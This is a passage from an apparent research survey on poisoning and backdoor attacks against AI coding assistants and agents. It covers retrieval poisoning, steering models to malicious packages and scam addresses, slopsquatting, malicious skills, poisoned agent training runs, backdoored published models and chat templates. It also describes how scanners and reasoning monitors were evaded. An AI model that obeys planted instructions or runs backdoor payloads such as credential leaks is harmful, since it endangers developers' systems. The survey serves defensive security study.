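None of these three studies also trained a model on its planted files, so a comparison with training has to draw on separate experiments. The clearest difference is in the range of models and tasks each attack affects. Gadey and colleagues' snippets worked on three models without adjustment, but each was effective mainly for its own task. Aghakhani and colleagues' 160 training files affected only the model that trained on them, but they changed its suggestions in real files from many other projects.

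Poisoned material that a model retrieves is also easier to remove than a backdoor trained into the model. Code Llama's flawed answers fell from 79 to 25 when safe snippets replaced the planted ones. The backdoors that Zhan and colleagues and Tran and colleagues trained into their models at least partly survived further fine-tuning. Security advice in the prompt halved the attack's success on Qwen 3.5, but a request for secure code had almost no effect on Tran and colleagues' larger poisoned model. The models and the advice differed, so this contrast is only suggestive.

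A planted document can affect a project even after someone deletes it. In LAP's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great* (2026), the developer Mickey Shmueli gave coding agents two planted guides that told them to add a rule to the project's instruction file, which agents read again in later sessions. The rule required a made-up package. Across 80 runs with each of three Claude models, the requirement ended up in the file 71 times with Haiku, 46 times with Sonnet and 15 times with Opus. Shmueli had told the agents to follow the setup steps in the documentation, which made the attack more likely to succeed, and did not measure whether later sessions obeyed the rule.

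Poisoned training can lower a model's general coding scores, as it did for Tran and colleagues, but poisoned retrieval leaves the model unchanged, so testing the model alone would not detect it. However, the flawed answers resemble the planted document. On CodeBLEU, a measure of code similarity that runs from 0 to 1, Qwen's answers averaged 0.594 against Gadey and colleagues' planted snippets and 0.169 against the safe originals. An investigator with a record of what the assistant retrieved could use this comparison to find the source. The gap also suggests that the researchers rewrote many snippets more heavily than the log-file example, since an answer copied from a snippet with one changed call would resemble the original almost as closely as the planted version.

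### Whether a curated index prevents the attack

A company can keep outsiders' documents away from its assistant by indexing only code it has written and reviewed. Public documentation services are more open. Upstash's Context7, one of the most popular, had more than 8 million downloads, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* (2026). Context7's *Adding Libraries* explains that anyone can submit a public library without owning it. The service extracts code examples from the library's documentation and later refreshes them automatically, so the owner of a harmless library could add a flawed example after the service has accepted the library.

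Context7 screens what it receives using a trust score that affects a library's ranking and a two-stage filter for prompt injection, as Shannon describes in *Quality and Safety in Context7*. Prompt injection is text that tries to give the model new instructions. The trust score uses signs of reputation such as stars, followers and account age, some of which an attacker can inflate. The filter addresses a real problem, since researchers at Noma Labs found that one Context7 feature passed library maintainers' instructions to coding agents unchecked. But a CodePoisonRAG snippet contains only flawed code and a false comment, with no instructions, so a filter for prompt injection is unlikely to block it. Upstash also reviews user complaints and has updated or disabled hundreds of repositories as a result, so unsuitable material does get past the initial checks.

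Human maintainers decide which contributed documents to accept into Context Hub, which the AI researcher Andrew Ng launched in March 2026. In its README, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *Context Hub* page, the project promises "curated, versioned docs" and invites readers to contribute. By ThreatCluster's count, the maintainers had accepted 58 of 97 closed proposals. LAP found no automatic check of the content at any stage, though Shmueli develops a competing tool and has an interest in the result. Shmueli also served the planted guides from a local disk and never submitted them, so the experiment does not show whether the maintainers would have noticed anything wrong. An unfamiliar package name might well have caught their attention, but to reject the log-file snippet, they would have had to spot one changed call beneath a comment that the code checks every path.

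## Steering assistants to malicious packages and web addresses

Most of the payloads so far have been flaws in the code itself, such as a call that skips escaping. An attacker can also leave the code correct and change only a name in it. Programs rely heavily on packages, which are reusable pieces of software that developers install by name from public registries. The largest registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. According to *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), anyone with an email address can upload to them, and neither reviews first uploads.

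A script that draws a chart with `matplotlib_safe` can be identical, apart from the name, to one that uses the real package `matplotlib`. If an attacker has registered the name `matplotlib_safe`, installing the package can run the attacker's code on the developer's computer. The package may still draw the chart correctly, so nothing seems wrong. A web address can do similar harm, because whoever runs the server can misuse the data a program sends to it.

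Static analysis of the developer's code doesn't help much, because the harmful part is in the registry or on the server. In *ImportSnare*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) got DeepSeek-V3 to recommend packages with names an attacker might choose, and ran three code checkers on its answers. For the three packages they compared, the answers didn't differ significantly from normal ones in number of security warnings or in quality and style scores. Answers in the `matplotlib_safe` test averaged 0.10 security warnings, compared with 0.13 without the attack. An attacker who uses a name as the payload therefore doesn't need the disguises that CodeBreaker applies to insecure code.

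### A stolen wallet

Probably the closest thing to a real case of this attack happened in November 2024. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs it from the chat that the victim published. The victim had asked ChatGPT for a script to buy a cryptocurrency token, and the first versions were harmless. The victim then specified a popular trading platform that had no official API. ChatGPT responded with code that sent the wallet's private key, which gives full control of its money, to a domain that sounded like an official service. The victim fixed errors in the script over several rounds with ChatGPT's help. Thieves took about $2,500 within 30 minutes of the first successful run.

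The thieves had published documentation for their fake service on GitHub, Stack Exchange, Medium and Postman, a site for developers who work with web services. ChatGPT then recommended the service to a user they had never met, as a poisoned assistant would. But the documentation could have fooled a human reader too, and it doesn't prove that the thieves were writing for language models. The code also contained a visible warning sign, since a legitimate trading service doesn't need a customer's private key.

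### Scam addresses in ordinary answers

Chen and colleagues tested whether the theft was a rare accident. They started with about 307,000 addresses from two lists of known scam sites and found 28,570 pages that they could still read. A language model read the text of each page and wrote programming requests that the page might seem to answer. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3) then wrote code for these requests without searching the web. The researchers extracted every web address from the code and counted a program as malicious if at least one of three scam detectors flagged an address in it.

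The models wrote more than a million programs, and an average of 4.24% contained a malicious address. The rate ranged from 3.19% to 5.94%, depending on which model wrote the requests and which answered them. Because every request started from a scam page, the rate is closer to the risk for a developer who wants the kind of service that scammers pretend to offer, and does not apply to programming in general.

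The researchers then collected 1,377 requests that had led all four models to produce a malicious address, after checking by hand that a developer might plausibly make them. They gave these requests to seven models released in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a malicious address for 12.9% of them, GPT-5 for 22.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 for 34.3%. The other four models did so for 43.4% to 47.3%. Gemini's rate was low largely because it refused 40% of the requests. Of the answers it completed, 22.3% were malicious, close to GPT-5's 24.7%.

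These rates are high partly because the researchers chose requests on which models had already failed. GPT-4o was one of those models, yet in a later test it produced a malicious address for only 50.04% of the requests. Leaving out the 342 requests that mentioned a scam site, whose address a model might simply have repeated, hardly changes the results. The rates then range from 13.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 48.8% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

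Since the models had no access to the web, the results are good evidence that scam material had entered the training data of several companies. A model could also make up an address that a scammer happens to own, which the audit cannot always rule out. The results also don't prove that anyone meant to poison a model, because companies that collect training data from the web also pick up pages that scammers publish to deceive people. Chen and colleagues planted no pages themselves, so their results don't show how many an attacker would need to get an address into a model.

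### Package names that models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and trying to install them normally fails. In slopsquatting, an attacker registers a package under one of these nonexistent names, so that people who follow the recommendation install the attacker's code. The attacker only needs to find out which nonexistent names the model tends to produce, and doesn't need to influence the model.

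In 2023, the security researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models were recommending a package called "huggingface-cli". This is the name of a real command, but no package had that name. Lanyado uploaded an empty package under it, which received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Automated systems also download packages, so the number of people who followed a model's advice is unknown.

Joseph Spracklen and colleagues published the first large measurement of how often models invent package names in 2025. As Churilov recounts, they had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the package names they produced, and open models invented 21.7%. The study found 205,474 different invented names. In April 2026, Churilov gave the same questions to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers. The table shows the results as percentages.

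| Model | Invented names, Python | Invented names, JavaScript | Invented names, both | Answers with an invented name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38 | 2.04 | 3.63 | 2.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13 | 1.67 | 4.09 | 2.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64 | 2.74 | 4.77 | 3.39 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51 | 2.93 | 4.80 | 2.66 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95 | 2.67 | 5.02 | 2.15 |

The first three columns give the share of all package names mentioned. GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest figure in the last column mainly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the questions. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, did about as well as the commercial ones, so the large gap between open and commercial models in 2024 had disappeared among leading models. Smaller open models may still invent far more names.

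Commercial models had improved little, if at all. The best model in the earlier study, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%, about the same as Claude Haiku 4.5's. Churilov first published rates of 4.62% to 6.10% for the newer models in May 2026, then lowered them by about a fifth in November after checking every name against the live registries. Many of the names first counted as invented had come from correct code. For example, Python developers write `import cv2` to use a package that they install as `opencv-python`. The 2024 figures probably contain some errors of the same kind, so the comparison may overstate the newer models' improvement.

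An attacker gains most from names that many models invent. All five models invented the same 104 names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. More than half of these differ from a real package's name by one character. An attacker could not register all of them, because four of the npm names belong to a section of the registry that one organisation controls, and PyPI blocks some names. When Churilov sent PyPI's security team a longer, earlier version of the list, the team replied that outsiders could register 41 of the Python names on it.

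Churilov estimates that searching for invented names on this scale costs only about $1,160 in model usage fees, and registering the names is free. However, each name reaches few people. The 104 shared names appeared 2,699 times in total, an average of about 26 times each, or once in roughly every 7,700 answers. An attacker would need a name that comes up unusually often, many names, or a very large number of developers asking similar questions.

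Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for about six months, which allowed a test of whether publication attracts attackers. By November 2026, people had registered one of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, or about 1% of each group. The comparison could have detected only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%. Registration doesn't prove bad intent, since researchers and registries also reserve names. But one of the newly registered packages contained malware, which npm removed. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware.

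Models can invent other kinds of names too. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) describes attacks that exploit what happens when a user asks a coding agent to copy a GitHub repository and the agent guesses its address. The researchers registered such addresses and got agents including Cursor and Gemini CLI to use tools or run commands as the attacker wanted in 20% to 65% of trials.

Genuine documentation can also point to a name that nobody owns, even when neither the model nor an attacker made that name up. Many websites publish a file called llms.txt with information for AI agents. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code inside corporate networks* (2026) reports that researchers found unclaimed references in these files on 120 domains. The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026) reports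 that they registered one of the package names, and a coding agent at a Fortune 500 company contacted their server in less than an hour.

### Malicious skills

An attacker can choose a package name and get the assistant to recommend it, instead of waiting for the model to make a mistake. Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Me, Import This*, do this with skills, reusable instruction files that a coding agent loads along with each task. Skills can tell the agent which libraries to prefer or how to lay out a project, and developers often download them from public marketplaces or copy them from other projects. The researchers call their attack Dependency Steering because programmers call the packages that a program needs its dependencies.

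The attacker takes a harmless skill and adds a short passage that reads like a company security policy, without changing the model's weights or the developer's request. In the main experiment, the passage promoted `awesome_request` as a replacement for `requests`, a popular Python package for communicating with websites. One language model wrote versions of the passage, the target model used each version in a programming task, and another language model scored how fully the resulting code adopted the package. The system saved the ideas behind successful passages and used them to write better ones.

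Liu and colleagues kept a tenth of the requests for testing. The table shows the percentage of these that led the model to import or install the attacker's package. A plain recommendation tells the agent to prefer the package, while the optimised passage comes from the search just described.

| Model | Generated requests, plain recommendation | Generated requests, optimised passage | Stack Overflow questions, plain recommendation | Stack Overflow questions, optimised passage |
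|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion parameters | 7.1 | 78.6 | 1.5 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 11.7 | 35.1 | 12.5 | 21.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 66.7 | 89.7 | 27.3 | 31.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 61.3 | 93.6 | 21.7 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion | 87.5 | 100.0 | 27.6 | 62.1 |

The attack was much less successful on real questions from Stack Overflow than on questions written by a language model. The Qwen percentages seem to rest on only about 30 requests each, so small differences between them mean little. Still, the largest Qwen model was the most vulnerable, probably because it is better at following instructions, including the attacker's. The researchers tested only open models with up to 32 billion parameters, not the commercial agents that most developers use.

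Almost all of the effect must come from the attack, because a clean model would be very unlikely to recommend `awesome_request`. Clean models do write insecure code, so an unfamiliar package name is a clearer sign of tampering than a missing input check. An investigator can also use the name to find the attacker's code.

A reader who opened the malicious skill might also notice the package name. The success rates in the table come from a version of the search that ignored how suspicious the passage looked and allowed it to mention the package openly. In a separate test, splitting the name into parts made little difference, but removing it or heavily obscuring it reduced the success rate to zero, because the model has to get the name from the skill.

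Automated scanners still missed most of the malicious skills. Two of three static scanners found nothing, and the third rated the skills as low risk. Of four scanners that used language models or other machine learning, only Snyk's detected them. SandyClaw, which runs a skill in an isolated environment and monitors what it does, also identified them as malicious. The researchers then gave these two tools' reports to the model that wrote the passages. The next version passed Snyk's test, and SandyClaw rated it only "suspicious". This version still worked in 65.5% of cases on the smallest Qwen model, down from 89.7%.

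### Planted manuals

The attack by Ye and colleagues puts the attacker's package into documentation that an assistant looks up while it works. Unlike the CodePoisonRAG snippets, which fit one task each, these documents have to work for requests the attacker cannot predict. The attacker therefore collects many typical questions about a popular package, finds the existing documents that best match them, and plants copies with two additions.

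The first addition helps the retriever find the document. It is a string of up to 20 tokens, usually meaningless to a person, at the end of a line. For a document $D$ and a set of typical questions $Q$, the attacker looks for the string $\Delta$ that maximises the average similarity

$$\frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \text{sim}(q,\, D + \Delta),$$

where sim is the cosine similarity of the embeddings. The second addition is a comment next to the line that imports the package, which recommends the attacker's version as safer or more reliable. Several language models suggest wordings, and the attacker translates these into eight languages. A small model on the attacker's own computer shows which version makes the attacker's package name most probable.

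The researchers tested the attack on questions they had not used to build the documents. The table shows the percentage of answers that imported the attacker's package.

| Real package (attacker's name) | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| matplotlib (matplotlib_safe), Python | 3.2 | 67.7 | 9.7 | 27.4 | 19.4 | 25.8 |
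| pandas (pandas_v2), Python | 2.3 | 36.0 | 38.4 | 16.3 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| seaborn (malware_seaborn), Python | 20.0 | 53.3 | 46.7 | 53.3 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| requests (requstss), Python | 0.0 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| scraper (rsscraper), Rust | 28.6 | 63.3 | 67.3 | 65.3 | 46.9 | 95.9 |
| uuid (uuid_safe), JavaScript | 0.0 | 10.3 | 1.3 | 10.3 | 3.8 | 5.1 |

The paper's abstract reports success rates of over 50% for matplotlib and seaborn, but for matplotlib only GPT-4o-mini reached that level, and the other five models stayed below 30%. Names that sound like an improved version of a package generally worked better than misspellings, which the models tended to correct. Even `malware_seaborn` succeeded in up to 53.3% of cases, though the seaborn tests seem to have used only 15 questions. These models are now old, and the results don't show how current ones would respond. LAP's later experiment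 with planted guides suggests that the problem persists, since all three Claude models sometimes wrote the made-up package into a project's instructions.

The attack in the matplotlib test was harder than it looks from the share of planted documents, which was only 0.15% of the collection. The researchers equate 0.01% of the collection with about 3% of the documents that mention matplotlib, so 0.15% is probably close to half of them. On average, more than seven of the ten documents the assistant looked up were poisoned. However, the attack began to have an effect at 0.01%. A real attacker may also not know which retriever the assistant uses. When the researchers tested documents built for one retriever on three others, the success rate for a fake version of scikit-learn fell from 45.2% to 12.9% on one and to zero on the other two.

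### Checking that a name is real

An assistant can catch wrong package names by checking that each one exists in the registry before showing its answer. But an unregistered name is harmless, because the installation fails. It becomes dangerous when an attacker registers it, and then it passes the check. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, therefore also run names that exist through a simple classifier, which uses features of the name, the number of maintainers and whether the package's page links to GitHub.

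Raj and Sahu ran this detector on answers from two Llama models. It flagged 179 package names, 90 of which already existed on PyPI. They conclude that a registry check alone misses half the problem, but this is too strong, because at least 52 of those 90 were names such as `pil` and `faiss`, which correct programs import from packages with slightly different names. The models did not invent these names, though they can still be dangerous if a developer tries to install them under the import name. The detector also relies mostly on the number of maintainers and the GitHub link, and an attacker could fake both.

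Another method prevents the model from writing an unknown name in the first place. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PackMonitor*, compare the model's output with a list of 706,618 PyPI packages while the model writes an installation command. Let $P(v)$ be the probability that the model gives to the next token $v$. PackMonitor sets $m(v)$ to 1 if at least one listed name is still possible after adding $v$, and to 0 otherwise. The software then picks the token using the probabilities

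$$P'(v) = \frac{m(v)\,P(v)}{\sum_u m(u)\,P(u)}.$$

If a model starts to write the invented package name "google-protobuf", which is not on the list, it can still write "google-", because many real names start that way, but it cannot complete the name.

In tests on five open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, the share of invented names fell to zero from between 3.3% and 8.4%. Answers took 7% to 28% longer, and the models solved as many HumanEval problems as before. Fine-tuning DeepSeek-Coder on answers without invented names reduced its rate from 16.1% to 2.7% in a different test, but also reduced the share of HumanEval problems it solved from 72.6% to 45.7%.

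PackMonitor guarantees that the name is on the list, but the package may still be unsafe or not the one the developer needs. For example, a model that cannot finish "google-protobuf" may choose another real package that starts with "google-". The current version also covers only `pip install` commands, so an invented name can still appear in an import statement or a file that lists a project's packages. Updating the list helps developers use new packages, but it also adds any that attackers have registered since the last update. A company could avoid this by allowing only packages it has reviewed, but Ye and colleagues warn that such strict lists would make models rely even more on a few popular packages.

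Chen and colleagues recommend checking every web address in the code against lists of known scams, which none of the production models they tested appeared to do. General safety filters missed most of the malicious answers. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of about 3,450, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 8.4%. Letting GPT-4o search the web and telling it to check each address lowered its rate of malicious answers from 50.0% to 29.4%. A list of known scams would have caught more, but such lists contain only sites that someone has already reported. The audit found 62 scam sites missing from a major list.

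Models can also refuse to recommend a package they don't recognise. In Raj and Sahu's tests, Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters refused six of ten requests that tried to make it use a fake package. Such a refusal doesn't depend on the registry, so it could protect a developer even after an attacker has registered the name, although the model might also reject genuine packages newer than its training data. Training a model to refuse more often does depend on the registry if the model's developers use it to decide which names are fake. Churilov describes a method by Spracklen and other researchers that uses the registry this way to make a model unlearn invented names. They point out that the method will treat a name as valid if an attacker registers it before the training.

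## Backdoors in coding agents that run commands

An unsafe line of code causes harm only after several other steps. In the Flask example, the developer has to accept the suggestion and publish the site, and the attacker then has to find the flaw and persuade a visitor to follow a crafted link. Until then, a reviewer or a scanner can still catch the line in the file. A malicious package works faster, but someone has to install it.

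A coding agent can carry out an attack itself. If a backdoor makes it run a command that sends the developer's passwords to a server, the attack is complete when the command finishes, and the project's code may contain no trace of it. Zhan and colleagues trained agents to leak a file of passwords and keys in this way. The possible damage depends on the agent's permissions, which are often the same as the developer's.

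### How agents act and what they learn from

An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the program that connects the model to the computer. Claude Code and Codex are harnesses in this sense, and developers can run them with models from other companies. At step $k$, the harness gives the model a context $c_k$, which contains standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the developer's request and a record of everything so far. The model $f_\theta$ responds with an action:

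$$a_k = f_\theta(c_k).$$

The action is either a closing message to the developer or a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and fills in its settings. One tool might read a file and another might run a command in the terminal. The harness checks that the call has the right form, carries it out, and appends the call and its result $o_k$ to the context:

$$c_{k+1} = c_k \oplus (a_k, o_k).$$

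The loop continues until the model sends its final message. File names, file contents and web pages enter the context as results, so a trigger can reach the model without the developer typing or even seeing it. A malicious call passes the harness's check if it has the right form.

Companies teach models to work in this loop by fine-tuning them on recorded runs. Paying people to produce the recordings is expensive, so many companies have a strong "teacher" model attempt thousands of tasks. They then keep the successful runs and train a cheaper "student" model to imitate them. The training loss usually covers only the teacher's actions, so the student learns which call to make after a given result. To poison such a dataset, an attacker needs runs in which a harmful call follows the trigger.

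### Poisoned recordings

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested three places where an attacker could interfere with this process: the dataset, the base model and the teacher's environment. The agents handled customer service for a simulated shop and airline, or carried out tasks on websites. None of them wrote code, so the results apply to coding agents only by analogy. In every test, the payload was a call that sent private information, such as the customer's details or the user's goal, to the attacker's server.

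In the first test, a developer unknowingly trains on runs supplied by the attacker. With 100 poisoned runs added to about 4,000 clean ones from the shop, a 7-billion-parameter agent leaked data in 97% of the tasks that contained the trigger. The rate was 1% with 80 poisoned runs and zero with 40. For the web agent, whose training set had 45,000 single steps, the rate was 99% with 454 poisoned steps, and 225 was the smallest number that had any effect.

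Because the threshold is so sharp, a filter would only have to find enough poisoned runs to bring the number below it. None of the four safety models that Boisvert and colleagues tried as filters found more than 8% of the poisoned samples, far too few. One also flagged half of the clean shop runs because they contained customers' addresses and card numbers.

The trigger's wording also affected how often the attack worked. With 5% of the web data poisoned, a trigger of about 100 tokens that read like normal page text worked in 98.2% of tasks, while a random-looking string of the same length worked in 8.4%.

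The second test assumes that the attacker publishes a poisoned model and a developer fine-tunes it on clean data. After training on as many as 5,000 clean examples, the customer-service agents still leaked data in more than 90% of triggered tasks, and the web agents did so every time. Zhan and colleagues' backdoors mostly disappeared under similar treatment. One likely reason is the poison rate, which Boisvert and colleagues had set at 25% or 50% for their starting models. Nearly all the clean examples for the customer-service agents were also general tool-use exercises, with only 70 from the airline tasks.

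In the third test, the attacker controls only a website or tool that the teacher happens to use, not the dataset or the model. The attacker hides text on the page instructing the teacher to make the harmful call. If the teacher follows the instruction, the recording enters the training set as an example of good behaviour. In the web experiment, other language models first discarded runs that made little sense, but 1,242 poisoned steps out of 54,000 still got through. For a coding agent, the equivalent would presumably be a public repository with hidden instructions in one of its files.

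Training on these recordings raised the rate at which the customer-service agent obeyed the hidden text from 17% to 100% of tasks, and the web agent's rate from 41% to 92%. The trigger was the hidden text itself, so the attack made the agents much more susceptible to prompt injection, which is a smaller achievement than teaching them to respond to a harmless-looking phrase.

Agents got better at their tasks after training on poisoned data, so a developer who checked only task completion would have had no reason to suspect the data. Training on the recordings from the compromised shop raised the share of completed tasks from 23% to 44%, and the web agent improved from 0.6% to 16%. Agents trained on directly poisoned data completed about as many tasks as those trained on clean data.

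Boisvert and colleagues also had three of OpenAI's GPT-5 models check the agents' actions during the tests. In the website tests, GPT-5 mini caught every malicious action without a false alarm, but the larger GPT-5 caught only 29%. In the customer service tests, the three models raised false alarms in 34% to 89% of harmless cases. Sending data to a server is a normal part of customer service work, so the checker has to judge from the whole conversation whether a transfer is legitimate. Coding agents also download and upload things constantly, so a checker would probably have the same difficulty with them.

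### A published model with hidden tool calls

*Kerkoporta*, by researchers at Northeastern University and Microsoft, describes an attack on coding agents. It assumes the attacker fine-tunes an openly available model and publishes the result, perhaps as a version improved for programming, and that developers download and run it on their own computers. The attacker controls all the training but cannot choose the victim or the harness.

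Earlier attacks on agents trained the model to write the malicious action as ordinary text, which each harness interpreted in its own way. Current models produce structured tool calls that many harnesses accept, so a backdoor that makes the model produce a malicious call can work in more than one product.

The researchers recorded about 2,400 successful programming runs by a large Qwen3.5 model in Claude Code. In the poisoned copies, they inserted an artificial keyword into something the agent had read and added the payload to its next action. Each poisoned run had a clean counterpart without the keyword, in which the agent simply carried on, much like the good examples that Schuster and colleagues used for targeting. The study gives the poison rate $\rho$ relative to the original clean runs, so the poisoned share of the whole training set is

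$$p = \frac{\rho}{1 + 2\rho}.$$

A rate of 50% thus means 1,200 poisoned runs out of 4,800, or a quarter of the training set.

There were three payloads. The first deleted the project folder, which ended the task. The second changed a settings file so that the computer sent the attacker a copy of every command the developer ran afterwards. The third opened a connection that let the attacker control the machine. With the second and third, the agent still finished the developer's task. To test the models, the researchers hid the keyword in five public repositories and gave the agent harmless jobs, such as listing the files or reporting the version number. The table shows how often the payload ran successfully, in per cent.

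| Payload | 4 billion parameters, 25% rate | 4 billion, 50% rate | 9 billion, 25% rate | 9 billion, 50% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the project folder | 63.4 | 84.4 | 49.2 | 94.0 |
| Copy commands to the attacker | 32.7 | 94.8 | 58.4 | 84.1 |
| Open remote control | 44.3 | 89.7 | 57.9 | 89.0 |

Without the keyword, the payload appeared only with the larger model and the remote-control attack at the 50% rate, in 5% of runs. These averages leave out runs in which the agent never came across the keyword. Counting all 100 runs lowers the 94.8% in the table to 85%. The sample was also small, with only five repositories, and results varied greatly between them. At the 25% rate, the smaller model never ran any payload in one repository but ran them in 90% to 95% of cases in another.

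The attack needed far more than the 100 poisoned runs that were enough for Boisvert and colleagues' shop agent, probably because the tests differed. The shop agent was tested on new tasks in the same simulated shop where the teacher had made the recordings. The Kerkoporta agents also did well on tasks like those in their training data, with success rates of at least 86% at the 25% rate. The artificial keyword may also have made the backdoor harder to learn, as random-looking triggers did for the web agent.

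### What the agent's reasoning reveals

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act. In the poisoned runs, this reasoning included statements that the trigger was present and that the payload should follow. When the researchers left these statements out, the attack's success rate in the five repositories fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger one. The larger model still ran the payload 60.9% of the time on familiar tasks, so it had learned the backdoor only for situations like those in its training.

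Like the hidden sentence about formatting that Tran and colleagues' models put at the start of their answers, these statements seem to help the model act on the trigger in new code. A program that monitors the agent's reasoning could detect them, but a developer who reads only the closing message would not see them, because that message covers just the requested task. Such monitoring may not remain effective. *Kerkoporta* cites a separate study, with several of the same researchers, that trained a model to produce the attacker's output while its reasoning looked harmless.

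### Repairing the model's skills

Poisoning made the models worse at programming, which might have deterred users. So the researchers added a short period of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for solving tasks. The table shows average scores on two sets of programming tasks and the success rate of the attack that copies the developer's commands.

| Model | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success |
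|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, original | 31.0 | 42.9 | – |
| After poisoning | 24.1 | 38.1 | 94.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | 35.6 | 40.9 | 96.2 |
| 9 billion parameters, original | 40.9 | 54.3 | – |
| After poisoning | 35.8 | 47.4 | 84.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 36.5 | 47.3 | 83.8 |

According to the study, this step recovers most or all of the lost performance. That is true of the smaller model, but the larger one barely improved unless one excludes the tasks on which it ran out of time. It is also unfair to compare the smaller model's improved TerminalBench-Lite result with the original model's, because the original had no extra training. The step barely affected the backdoor in either model, consistent with Zhan and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning left whatever remained of their backdoors in place.

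The backdoors in these models also worked in harnesses that were not used in training. The success rate for the smaller model was 97% in Claude Code, 74% in an open-source harness called Pi and 37% in Codex, where the model has to write terminal commands in a different form. For the larger model, the rates were 91%, 77% and 63%.

An attacker can also restrict the backdoor to one product. The researchers trained versions that ran the payload only when the keyword was present and the harness offered a scheduling tool specific to Claude Code. These versions succeeded in 63% and 95% of runs with the tool and never without it. A company that tested such a model in a different harness, or in Claude Code with that tool removed, would not trigger the backdoor even if it knew the keyword.

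In *Trained to betray*, a post for security teams on Microsoft's blog, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned models can both let an attacker run code on the victim's machine. Three of them also worked on *Kerkoporta*, so their warning is not independent support for its results.

### Planting a command in web text

An attacker may not need to supply a model or any recorded runs. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) assume only that the attacker can publish text that ends up in a company's pretraining data. The company does all later training on clean data. The payload is a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can replace the script at any time without changing the command the model learned.

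The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used fine-tuning, training on human preferences and reinforcement learning to turn the models into agents that operate a terminal. One trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which might occur naturally on computers at that company. The other was a rare string of punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it.

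The researchers also compared two kinds of poisoned document. Demonstrations were mock conversations in which a user mentions the trigger and an assistant replies with the command. Declarations stated the connection between trigger and command in ordinary prose, such as a routine repair note mentioning that a certain folder now requires the command. The table shows the percentage of test requests for which the finished 4-billion-parameter agent included the command in at least one of 32 attempts.

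| Trigger | Declarations | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| File path | 92.7 | 3.2 |
| Rare string | 10.5 | 0.0 |

Hu and colleagues suggest that later training on clean conversations overwrites the way of replying that a model learns from demonstrations, but never contradicts the supposed fact it learns from declarations. The experiment does not test this explanation directly. The result is still a problem for anyone who filters training data, because technical prose is much harder to recognise than mock conversations. However, all the poisoned documents for one attack contain the same command and web address, so a filter that looks for unknown addresses mentioned unusually often might find them.

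Clean models never produced the command, so the poison accounts for the whole effect. But the risk in a single attempt is lower than 92.7% and could be as low as 3% on average. Hu and colleagues counted the commands the agent wrote but did not run them, though a language model judged that 98.5% of those in the file-path test would have worked. The gap between the two triggers is hard to interpret because the file path was part of the user's request, while the rare string was in a block of text attached to an unrelated task.

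Larger models were more vulnerable. With declarations and the file path, the rate rose from 13.1% for the smallest model to 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. All three are tiny by current standards, and the largest wrote exactly the expected command for only about 12% of ordinary terminal tasks, whether or not it had been poisoned. It is unknown whether the trend continues in models hundreds of times larger.

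A share of 0.1% amounts to about 500,000 documents. With the rare string, cutting the number to 50,000 reduced the success rate in one series of tests from 20.0% to 0.8%, and with 2,500 documents the rate was 1.4%. The last two figures are too close to rank, since the researchers trained only one model for each. But 2,500 documents had far less effect here than 250 did in Souly and colleagues' experiment, where the model only had to produce gibberish. The number of documents an attacker needs evidently depends on what the model has to learn and how much later training the backdoor has to survive.

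A fixed command is also simpler than the insecure code in earlier attacks, because the model can memorise it word for word. Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoned pretraining data could make an agent write subtle flaws suited to each project.

### A backdoor outside the weights

In all of these attacks, the backdoor is in the model's weights. Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, instead put it in the chat template, a small program that comes with a model and formats each conversation for it. Their change, which takes fewer than ten lines, makes the template check whether the user's latest message contains a trigger phrase. If it does, the template adds a hidden instruction above the application's own instructions, and the model follows it as it would any other.

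This attack assumes that a developer downloads a repackaged copy of a model from a stranger, which is common. Model companies often publish only full-size versions, and volunteers compress them to fit on ordinary computers. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted about 1.8 million files in the most popular format for compressed models, each containing its template. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models there and report that the site's security scans raised no warning. They later removed the files.

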